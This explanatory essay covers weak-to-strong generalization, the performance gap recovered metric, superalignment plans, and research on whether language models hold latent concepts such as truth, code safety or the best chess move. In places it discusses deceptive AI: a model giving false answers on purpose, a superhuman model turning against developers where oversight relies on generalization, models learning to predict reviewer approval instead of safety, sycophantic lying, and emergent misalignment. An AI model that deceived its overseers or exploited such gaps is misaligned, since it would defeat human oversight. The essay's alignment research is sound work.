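# What weak-to-strong generalization assumes about a strong model's latent concept of the intended task

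## Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

A capable model trained on the answers of a less capable one often becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the name in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which was motivated by the limits of human supervision. Developers steer language models largely through human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's responses, and training reinforces the kind they prefer. RLHF works well as long as the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. It is much less clear what it does once a model writes a million lines of complicated code and no rater can tell whether the code is safe to run.

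Weak-to-strong methods assume that the capable model already represents the task people have in mind, so their flawed labels only need to identify it. How reasonable this assumption is depends on what such models represent and how training selects one representation over others.

A language model starts out as a pretrained model, or base model, which is a neural network that developers have trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can continue almost any document, but it does not readily follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains the same network further, for a much shorter time, on examples of a particular task. Developers use fine-tuning to make reward models, which score responses to predict which of them a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the assistant using the reward model's scores in place of human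 ratings.

A network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those activations without changing the network. If a weighted sum of the activations can separate, for example, true statements from false ones, then the activations already contained that distinction before anyone trained the model to report it. Such a distinction is a latent concept. Elicitation means getting a model to use what it already represents, rather than teaching it something new.

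### The three-step experiment

Nobody can directly study people supervising a model far more capable than they are, because nobody would have the correct answers needed to evaluate it. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human supervisor and kept the correct answers for evaluation.

The OpenAI team first fine-tunes a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on ground truth, meaning the correct answers to some task. The supervisor then answers new questions, and its answers, some of them wrong, are the weak labels. Next, the team fine-tunes a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels. The student never sees the ground truth. Finally, the team fine-tunes another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its performance is the ceiling, which shows how well the large model does without the supervisor's errors in its training data. In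 a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Jan Leike, who co-led the team, says that half of the training data goes to the supervisor and the other half, with the supervisor's labels, goes to the student. The supervisor therefore never labels questions whose answers it trained on.

To score the outcome, Burns and colleagues define the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

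PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term measures performance on test questions, graded against ground truth. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% right, the student trained on its labels gets 72%, and the ceiling model gets 80%. The student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, so PGR is 0.6. A student that does as well as its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. A student that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0; at 55%, it would score −0.25.

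PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large an improvement is. A 12-point improvement from 60% would give a PGR of 1 if the ceiling were 72%. PGR also means very little when the supervisor's performance is close to the ceiling. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling, intuitively, as everything the strong model knows about the task. Strictly, it is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels with one particular recipe, which could reflect less than everything it knows.

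### What naive fine-tuning recovered in 2023

The students and supervisors were all base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. "Naive" fine-tuning means training on the weak labels without correcting their errors. The researchers held out the largest model and about half of the language tasks during the project because they were repeatedly checking their methods against ground truth.

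There were three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 standard language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and the sentiment of a text, all converted into two-way classification with roughly balanced classes, so that guessing gets about half of them right. In the second, the model had to give the best first move in a chess puzzle. The third used OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT's reward models, and the job was to predict which of two responses a human rater had preferred. (Burns and colleagues stopped there. They did not go on to train an assistant against the resulting reward model.)

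| Task | PGR under naive fine-tuning | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | above 20% even across very large gaps; often above 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors; can pass 40% when the gap is small | falls |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | usually about 10%; almost never above 20% | little improvement |

The paper's best-known result is that strong students outperform their weak supervisors on nearly every task. On the language benchmarks, larger students also recover more of the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct labels. On chess, however, stronger students of the same supervisor recover a smaller share of that gap. If human supervision of future models resembles the chess case, students will recover a smaller share as they grow more capable, which is when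 the problem starts to matter.

The reward modeling result is arguably the most important of the three, because this task is the closest to what developers do when they align an assistant. Leike said in a 2024 talk that he really cared about reward modeling and not much about the language benchmarks. The reward modeling curves were mostly flat. He took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, meaning that a very strong model trained on human labels would use much less than its full ability, though he also called this reasoning by analogy, since people are not small language models. The researchers became a little less confident between versions of the paper. In 2023 they wrote that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models, and in the conference version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024), they wrote that it "may scale poorly".

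The basic effect also appears in openly available models, not only in OpenAI's private ones. EleutherAI's interpretability team used a model with half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5 0.5B) to supervise one with eight billion (Llama 3 8B) on 25 datasets. PGR was positive on 21 of them, and the other four were uninformative because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly. The 2023 results were weak on preferences between chat responses. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of AI agents raised PGR for this task to 0.97 on a public dataset where human tuning had reached 0.23, although one of the agents' leading methods gave no clear gain at production scale.

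### Why a copyist should do no better than its source

The training objective gives no reason to expect the student to outperform its supervisor. Fine-tuning on weak labels penalizes the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's answer, even when that answer is wrong. A student that fit the labels perfectly would reproduce the supervisor's mistakes and score a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues expect naive fine-tuning to end in perfect imitation if data is unlimited. EleutherAI's team concludes that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not minimizing its training loss too well.

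One might hope that the errors simply average out. They would if they were random, because a student cannot learn to predict a coin flip and would be left with the signal. But a small model's mistakes are not coin flips. They depend on the question, and a capable student could in principle learn the pattern. (Students do in fact pick up part of it.)

Burns and colleagues suggest that the student's grasp of the task comes mainly or entirely from pretraining rather than from the labels. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked for. On this account, the supervisor only has to elicit what the student already knows. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, uses the phrase "elicit their latent knowledge".

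Suppose a small model labels film reviews as favorable or unfavorable, and it gets most of them right but often misreads sarcasm. The rule "the review is favorable" fits its labels fairly well, while "the small model would call this review favorable" fits them perfectly. If a large model came out of pretraining with a well-developed distinction between praise and complaint, including sarcastic praise, a slight adjustment is enough to connect that distinction to its output. To follow the second rule, it would have to learn to predict the small model's mistakes. With limited data and a short training run, the large model can therefore learn the first rule even though the second fits the labels better. In Bayesian terms, as EleutherAI's team puts it, the data favor the supervisor's heuristics, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth.

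The original paper offers suggestive evidence that the strong model already has a latent concept of the intended task. Burns and colleagues repeated the language experiments with every parameter of the large model frozen, training only a linear probe on the weak labels, and saw qualitatively similar generalization. A linear probe can only weight and add up existing activations, so whatever let those students outperform their supervisors must have been in the pretrained network in a fairly accessible form. In EleutherAI's experiments, however, probes on a middle layer of Llama 3 did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on many datasets and only occasionally did better.

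The pretraining text probably contained many of the benchmark tasks in some form; simple science questions like those in one benchmark are common on the internet. Good answers may be unusually easy to elicit from a student that has already read human answers to such questions, and no such examples would exist for superhuman knowledge. To test whether this matters, Burns and colleagues used images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were linear probes on networks pretrained on images alone, without class labels. PGR was around 50%. This is decent evidence that elicitation does not require the model to have seen the task done before, at least for sorting images into categories, which is much simpler than judging whether a long piece of code is honest work.

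The claim that strong models already hold the right representations was an intuition when the paper appeared, as the wording shows. The 2023 version says that strong pretrained models "should already have good representations" of the tasks that matter for alignment, and the 2024 version says they "should intuitively already have" them.

### Its place in plans for superhuman models

The experiment belonged to a larger program. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which would then do most of the work of aligning systems far beyond it. People would still have to align that first researcher, and some of its output would be beyond them to check. The announcement named two sources of training signal for such work, scalable oversight and generalization, and followed them with validation of the finished model. (A last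 step was to train misaligned models on purpose, as a test of whether the whole pipeline catches them.)

Scalable oversight improves the labels. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike defined it to Filan as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult work. In his simplest example, one model writes code, a second writes a critique pointing out a bug, and a person only has to confirm that the bug is real. The approach relies on evaluation being easier than generation.

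Labels, however good, cover only the cases that people have checked, so the model has to generalize to the rest. Leike told Filan that he had originally hoped to avoid relying on this by making sure that the checked cases come from the same distribution as the unchecked ones, because neural networks generalize poorly and unpredictably beyond what they trained on. He changed his mind because it might be possible to understand such generalization well enough to use it.

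Validation checks whether the generalization has gone wrong, using methods such as interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. Leike wanted developers to keep these tests out of training so that no model is selected for passing them. Developers can also swap the roles. They could train one model through scalable oversight and another through weak-to-strong generalization, then compare the models' answers.

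Leike expressed reservations about his team's method in the essay *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, which he published alongside the paper. He wrote that applying it where nobody can check the answers means taking a "leap of faith on generalization", and that he was not a fan of doing so. A superhuman model could presumably work out where its developers are relying on this leap, which makes it a natural place for the model to turn against them. He thought the method could still be useful as a check on models trained in other ways.

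The plan also frees people from having to specify the wanted behavior so fully that a machine could follow the specification anywhere, which was an older hope in alignment. Hardly anyone knows how to write such a specification for honesty, let alone for morality. Leike's essay proposes the much easier task of training the model on questions that people can answer, though imperfectly, and letting it generalize the concept "truth" to questions they cannot. He made a similar argument about morality in conversation with Filan, saying that GPT-4 could already argue a moral case from several philosophical standpoints, so the open question was how to elicit that understanding and use it, for instance as a reward signal. The labels then only have to identify a concept that the model supplies, which is why Burns and colleagues list among their plan's assumptions that the concepts people care about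 will be natural to future systems.

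## The assumption stated as four premises

The argument about code that Burns and colleagues use to support the idea that strong models already represent the intended task has four steps:

1. The pretrained model can write complicated code.
2. A model that can write complicated code also knows whether the code follows the user's instructions.
3. The supervisor therefore does not need to teach the model how to make that judgment.
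4. The labels only need to get the model to report a judgment it can already make, so they can contain errors.

### From writing code to judging it

Most of the argument depends on step 2, which the paper supports only by intuition. Writing code and judging code are different tasks. If requests in a base model's training text usually come before code that meets them, the model can often produce good code by continuing the pattern, without judging whether the code is good. It may be even less able to judge code it would never have written, such as a program with a carefully hidden backdoor.

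There is also a reason to expect step 2 to hold. Code often appears in training text alongside test results, bug reports and reviewers' comments, and a model can predict these better if it keeps track of whether the code works. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, make a more general argument about truth, in reply to the claim that a system trained only to predict words cannot be sensitive to whether the words are true. They point out that an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make money. Likewise, a language model could track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. They don't conclude that it must, because accurate beliefs bring little advantage in some environments, and they treat the question as largely empirical.

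The experimental evidence on this is mixed. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning on correct labels averaged 82%. So for most tasks, a weighted sum of the final layer's activations could not fully recover the best answer the model could learn. The low PGR in reward modeling, the task closest to judging whether a response follows instructions, is also discouraging. Step 2 could still be true, since a model might be able to make the judgment but not learn to report it from weak labels. Step 4 therefore needs separate evidence.

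### What the plan takes for granted

An appendix to the 2023 paper names judgments that researchers might elicit from a superhuman model, such as whether a behavior endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether a behavior follows the user's instructions, and whether some code is safe to execute. The appendix also lists the assumptions behind this plan.

The assumption that the concepts people care about will be natural to future AI has three parts. First, the model has some "alignment-complete" concept, such as honesty. "Alignment-complete" apparently means that eliciting the concept would be enough for alignment. Second, the model extends the concept to new cases in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. Third, the concept is natural enough to the model that developers can feasibly elicit it.

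Burns and colleagues write that they "do not think these are necessarily valid assumptions by default", and that researchers should test them, work to make them true, or limit the damage if they are false. They write much more confidently in the paper's introduction.

Three other assumptions on the list affect how much the concept has to do:

- Base models are not deceptive. The authors assume that pretrained models will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals. Otherwise a model could have the right concept and still give false answers on purpose.
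- Elicited concepts are robust, or do not need to be. If developers turn the elicited judgment into a reward model, training will push the assistant toward whatever scores well, including cases the reward model gets wrong. The authors assume either that a little of this optimization is enough or that developers can make the judgment withstand more. At the opposite extreme, people would consult it by hand as an "oracle".
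- Human values do not need to be solved first. Hard philosophical questions about values, and about how to combine different people's values, can wait until a superhuman research model reliably avoids catastrophe. (Such a model may well run into those questions in its own research, however.)

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also limits how far the concept has to generalize. It says the first models that can automate alignment research will probably be only moderately superhuman, and suggests that the capability gap might be at most four orders of magnitude of effective compute.

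### Is this code safe to run?

Burns and colleagues do not break the assumption down any further, but it is easier to test as four separate premises:

- Existence: before it trains on any weak labels, the model represents a distinction that agrees with the intended task on the cases people can settle.
- Salience: the model readily brings that distinction to bear on the task, compared with rival concepts.
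- Selection: training on the weak labels ties the model's answers to that distinction, and not to a rival such as what the supervisor would say.
- Match: the distinction also gives the answers people would endorse on cases they cannot settle.

Suppose human reviewers label programs as safe or unsafe to run, making some mistakes, and developers fine-tune a strong model on the labels.

The existence premise fails if the model recognizes many known vulnerabilities but has no general distinction between safe and harmful programs. The labels might still teach it something about safety, but it would be learning from the reviewers, with no better understanding of its own to correct their mistakes. The other three premises describe a concept the model has, so they can hold only hypothetically, meaning that if pretraining had produced the concept, it would have been salient, the labels would have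 selected it, and it would have matched the intended task.

Salience fails if the model can tell safe code from harmful code when someone requests a security audit, but otherwise responds mainly to whether the code looks professional. Selection can still hold if the data include enough polished but harmful programs that the reviewers caught, though the developers would need more labels. Good labels can therefore make up for low salience, at least in principle. Salience is also the hardest premise to define, and Burns and colleagues list a good definition of it among their open questions.

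Now suppose the model readily distinguishes safe code from harmful code, but the reviewers reliably approve harmful programs whose comments explain every step. Their labels then fit "the reviewers would approve this" better than "this is safe". If the model learns to predict approval, selection has failed, and the model is what the literature on eliciting latent knowledge calls a human simulator.

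Match can fail even when training goes as planned. For example, the model's distinction might be whether running a program will damage a computer or leak data, and any program that harms people and that the reviewers can understand might also do one of these. The labels then select this distinction, and the student applies it without error. But the student will label a program as safe if it manipulates people in harmful ways without damaging a computer or leaking data, even though the reviewers would have called it unsafe if they had understood it.

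The assumption in the appendix covers existence, salience and match. Elsewhere, the paper warns of a danger to selection, which is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A low PGR could come from a failure of existence, salience or selection, and PGR alone cannot distinguish between them. A high PGR is some evidence for all three on the task tested, but it is little evidence for match, because experimenters can only grade answers they already know.

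### What it takes to have a concept

"The model represents safety" could mean that researchers can decode the distinction between safe and unsafe from the model's activations, that the model uses this distinction to produce its output, or that the model behaves as if it had the concept, whatever happens inside it.

Decoding is the weakest of these. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and rest entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't his beliefs, and he doesn't act on them. A probe might also find the wrong property, because "true" coincides almost perfectly with "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community" on statements that researchers can label with confidence. The probes Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed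 when they added the word "not" to statements. Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

Philosophers therefore usually require that the system use the information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly enough for an internal state R to represent a feature z. R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behavior related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. "Carries information" has an exact meaning here:

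I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R) > 0

H(z) is the uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink the printer had. But for someone who uses it to navigate, it represents only the streets. Yetman also distinguishes robust behavior from success. Someone who consistently holds the map upside down will get lost predictably, but still has a map. By the same reasoning, a model that deliberately writes unsafe code could be using a good concept of safety.

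Belief is more demanding. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes beliefs from other representations by their standard of correctness, which is truth, and treats a false belief as defective. This helps separate concepts that otherwise look alike. For example, a representation of what reviewers will approve is correct if they approve, even when the program is harmful. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to varying degrees. The table applies them to code safety.

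| Criterion | What it requires | Applied to code safety |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct on cases where the model should know the answer | Separates programs that experts have settled as safe or harmful |
| Coherence | Consistent across rewordings and logical combinations | Same verdict on two programs that do the same thing |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across subjects | One probe works for both web scripts and device drivers |
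| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to output | Altering the activations changes which code the model writes or warns about |

None of these is enough alone. For example, "believed by most Westerners" can be accurate on the test statements and reasonably coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they doubt that behavior alone can reveal stable beliefs. A language model can't be paid for an honest forecast, and even if it could be, the payment might not affect its answer.

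More recent evidence makes the behavioral approach look better than it did in 2024. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a quite undemanding behavioral test, close to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so when directly asked. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from a stronger idea, that a system has a belief if the hypothesis that it is rational and holds the belief predicts its actions well enough. They gave models 16 questions and decisions about each of 500 cases drawn from kidney disease screening, games of Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its responses to a case and used that number to predict its other responses. The predictions put responses in the right order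 roughly 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much worse for weaker ones.

Capable models therefore behave as if they had beliefs in these settings. But a model could behave just as coherently if it had a steady estimate of what a well-informed doctor would say instead of a belief about the patient.

Weak-to-strong methods need something between decoding and belief. The distinction has to be accessible enough for a little training to connect it to the output, but the model does not have to be using it beforehand. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found such a case in Maia-2, a model that predicts the moves of human chess players at a chosen skill rating. They picked positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, averaged about 96% accuracy,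 and this barely changed with the rating. The researchers then froze the rest of the network and retrained the output layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating. The information needed for better moves was there all along, and the model was not using it. (They trained on correct moves, however, which a weak supervisor could not reliably have supplied.)

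### The best move and the likely move

Chess also shows how hard it can be to tell which concept a model has. The pretraining data for the GPT-4 models included chess games, but only between players with an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, of 1800 or higher. These games record the moves people played, whereas the puzzles that Burns and colleagues used require the best move. A model could do well in pretraining by representing "what such a player would do" without representing "the best move".

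The two concepts agree on easy puzzles. An 1800-rated player should nearly always solve the paper's example puzzle rated 695 and will often miss the one rated 2253. We therefore can't tell from labels on easy puzzles which concept a student has learned. We can tell from labels on hard puzzles, but a weak supervisor is most likely to get those wrong.

Models trained on human games do represent how skilled the players are. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on 16 million games. A linear probe on its activations could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then added a "skill vector", a direction associated with stronger players, to the model's activations. This raised its win rate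 against a weak chess engine from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves, but only from 69.6% to 72.3% in games from the normal starting position. One explanation he offers is that the model treats random opening moves as a sign of weak players and predicts weak moves to follow, as a model of "what such a player would do" should.

The most likely move can still be better than any one player's choice. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both models played at about 1500 when the researchers had them almost always choose the most probable move. This works like a majority vote, which cancels out different players' mistakes but not the mistakes most players share. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Good play by a model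 trained on human games is therefore weak evidence that it represents the best move.

Burns and colleagues found that strong students with much weaker supervisors sometimes solved fewer puzzles than the same pretrained model did with no puzzle training. The labels had pulled the students away from something useful they already had, which looks like a failure of selection. But they may only have had a good sense of how strong players move. The Maia-2 experiment leaves the same doubt, because the correct moves there were ones the model already predicted for its highest-rated players. "What a strong player would do" therefore explains the recovery as well as "the best move" does.

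A better test would use chess positions where even the strongest players in the training data usually miss the best move. Engines can supply the answers for those positions, but there is no equivalent for code that no expert can evaluate.

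## Whether language models represent truth

Truth is the most heavily studied candidate for a latent concept. Burns and colleagues hope to elicit it, among other things, from a superhuman model, and it is convenient to study because researchers can write thousands of short statements that they already know to be true or false. As in chess, where a model might represent the best move or only the likely one, it is hard to tell which property the model represents. "Paris is in France" is true, widely believed, and likely to appear in text, and a probe that separates it from "Paris is in Canada" could be responding to any of these properties.

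### How to build a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a simple recipe, which they used on the LLaMA-2 models:

1. Write statements that are plainly true or plainly false, all on one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]."
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, over the period at the end, when the model has processed the whole sentence.
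3. Average the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻), and subtract: θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.
4. Take a new statement's activations x, measured from the overall average, and compute p(x) = σ(θᵀx). Here θᵀx is a weighted sum of the activations, and σ squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1. Above 0.5 counts as true.
5. Test the probe on statements of a different kind.

Suppose a model had only two activations. True statements average (3, 1) and false ones average (1, 1), so θ is (2, 0) and the overall average is (2, 1). A new statement at (2.5, 4) differs from that average by (0.5, 3). The weighted sum of these differences is 1, which gives a score of 0.73, so the probe classifies the statement as true. The second activation gets no weight because its average is the same for true and false statements.

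Many researchers instead find θ by logistic regression, which looks for the weights that best separate true from false training statements. Marks and Tegmark point out that the resulting direction can classify well and still differ from the one the model uses for truth. If the model also represents a statement's topic, along a direction that partly overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel the topic out, which tilts θ away from the truth direction.

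Most of the results below are AUROC scores, which give the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0.

### Whether the model uses the direction

A model can contain a distinction without using it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, a common kind of artificial neuron. For such a network to treat two groups of inputs as distinct features, their activations must be linearly separable at some layer, but this is not sufficient because a later layer can map both groups to the same point.

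Researchers therefore change the activations and see how this affects the output. In patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt containing two statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the unlabeled statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, saved the activations, and swapped them into the Chicago run one at a time. If a swap pushes the model toward TRUE, the activation at that position affects the answer. Some of the activations that had this effect were over the city's name, as expected. Others were over the end of the statement, where the model could be storing whether the whole statement is true.

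Steering tests a single direction. Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations of false statements, scaled so that, by the probe's own measure, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They then computed:

effect = (steered − false) / (true − false)

Each term is the model's probability of answering TRUE minus its probability of answering FALSE. An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. θ came from statements about cities and their negations, and was applied to statements about what Spanish words mean. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the difference-of-means direction to false statements had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97 in the other direction. The logistic regression direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes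 were about equally accurate as classifiers. A probe's accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that it has found something the model uses.

Later steering results are less impressive. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured how strongly it preferred the correct answer to a wrong one of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth increased the log-probability gap between the two answers by 0.05 on average. A general direction reduced the gap by 0.07, even though it separated true from false across every kind of truth tested. Both effects are small, and the general direction came partly from data on flattery, which may be why it did not help with factual questions.

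Steering is useful evidence that a model represents truth, even though weak-to-strong training doesn't require the model to already use the distinction between true and false. A probe can find a direction that works fairly well by combining many weak correlates of truth. This is less likely to have happened if moving the model's activations along that direction changes which statements it labels true.

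### One direction or several

Marks and Tegmark concluded that large enough models have a fairly abstract notion of truth. True and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y" in LLaMA-2-13B, but in the same direction in the 70B model. In both models, probes trained only on these number comparisons distinguished true from false statements about Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy.

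They were partly answering Levinstein and Herrmann, who had found that probes designed by Azaria and Mitchell failed on statements containing "not". More recent work suggests that such failures come from the probe, particularly from the layer where researchers place it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" classified such statements almost perfectly but got nearly all of their negations wrong. In these early layers, the model seems to represent something like whether the two names belong together, which "not" doesn't change. The same kind of probe handled negations well by the middle layers.

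The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Without it, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to facts, but with it they reached an average AUROC of 0.96.

Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the successes and failures, which is that models hold many truth directions, some general and some narrow. They wrote or adapted statements of five kinds:

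- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (statements that follow by inference)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether a described action is generally recognized as right)

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these transferred well to the others, but not to two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, the researchers asked science and mathematics questions twice, the second time with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. The model counted as lying if it switched from its original answer to the user's. For expectation-inverted lying, they used the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by true and false statements. Because the user expects falsehoods, the true statements count as lies. Ordinary truth probes scored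 about 0.55 on both.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But the labels complicate this conclusion, because they count true statements in the expectation-inverted set as lies. A direction for literal truth would therefore get almost all of that set wrong. The jointly trained probe gets it right, so it must be tracking something closer to "honest, given what the user expects" than to truth.

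The paper's most precise result concerns when probes transfer. Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, and had read low cosines as a sign that a model has several unrelated notions of truth. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 100. The ordinary cosine between two probes includes their differences along every dimension, while the weighted version ignores differences along those where statements barely differ. The weighted version predicts, with an R² of 0.98, how well a probe trained on one dataset will do on another, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. But computing it requires a probe for the second dataset, and therefore labels for that dataset.

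### What further training does to the direction

Most of these experiments used chat models, which developers have trained further to be helpful assistants, whereas the students in the original weak-to-strong experiments were base models. Ying and colleagues found that this further training makes models represent sycophantic lying less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Base models may therefore be better students in this respect, although 0.74 is still a poor score.

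Fine-tuning can also change which statements fall on the true side. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to play historical figures and tested them on falsehoods those figures would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. Persona fine-tuning used 300 questions answered in character. Open Character Training used a written description of the character's worldview, then trained the model on its own reflections in that role. For comparison, they also produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. The bad examples in this case were harmful medical advice.

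The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. "Shift" is how far training moved the falsehoods on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. The other columns show how often the model maintained a false claim when challenged, and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering another question.

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from it |
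|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The misaligned model had different falsehoods to defend. The shift of 0.28 is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities.)

A model can thus learn to assert falsehoods fluently while its truth direction hardly changes, which supports the hope that training on wrong labels leaves the underlying concept intact. The other rows support this hope less. Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction, to a cosine of about 0.58 with the original. The study included no training on a weak supervisor's labels, so it is unclear which row such training would resemble.

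### Typos, counting and arithmetic

When a probe fails on new data, either the model doesn't represent the distinction between true and false there or the probe has learned the wrong direction. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) largely ruled out the second explanation by training a new probe on each kind of altered text. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish. For each version they measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, as a proxy for how little the text resembles the training data.

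On simple true-or-false statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. They also got worse on three harder question sets, about as fast on the questions the model answered correctly as on the full set. Translation lowered performance more than its perplexity would suggest. Negation did not lower the nonlinear probe's performance, which again indicates that failures on statements with "not" come from the trained probes.

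Haller and colleagues infer that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar wording. When probed, the largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 70B, declined most steeply (a slope of −1.53, compared with −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B), which goes against the hope that scale produces a more abstract notion of truth. But when they asked Llama models directly whether statements were true, larger models held up slightly better. If knowledge had become more brittle with size, the direct answers should have worsened too, so the larger model's activations may instead be harder for a probe to read.

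For weak-to-strong generalization, the difficulty of statements matters more than typos. Poulis and colleagues made statements about cities progressively harder to check without requiring any new kind of knowledge. Probes did well on single facts, negations and pairs of facts joined by "and". They did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on the two-city version scored 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. The model therefore represented the difference between true and false five-city statements to some extent, but along a different direction. Arithmetic was similar. Probes trained on one operation worked on one operation but got worse with two and three, and even a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

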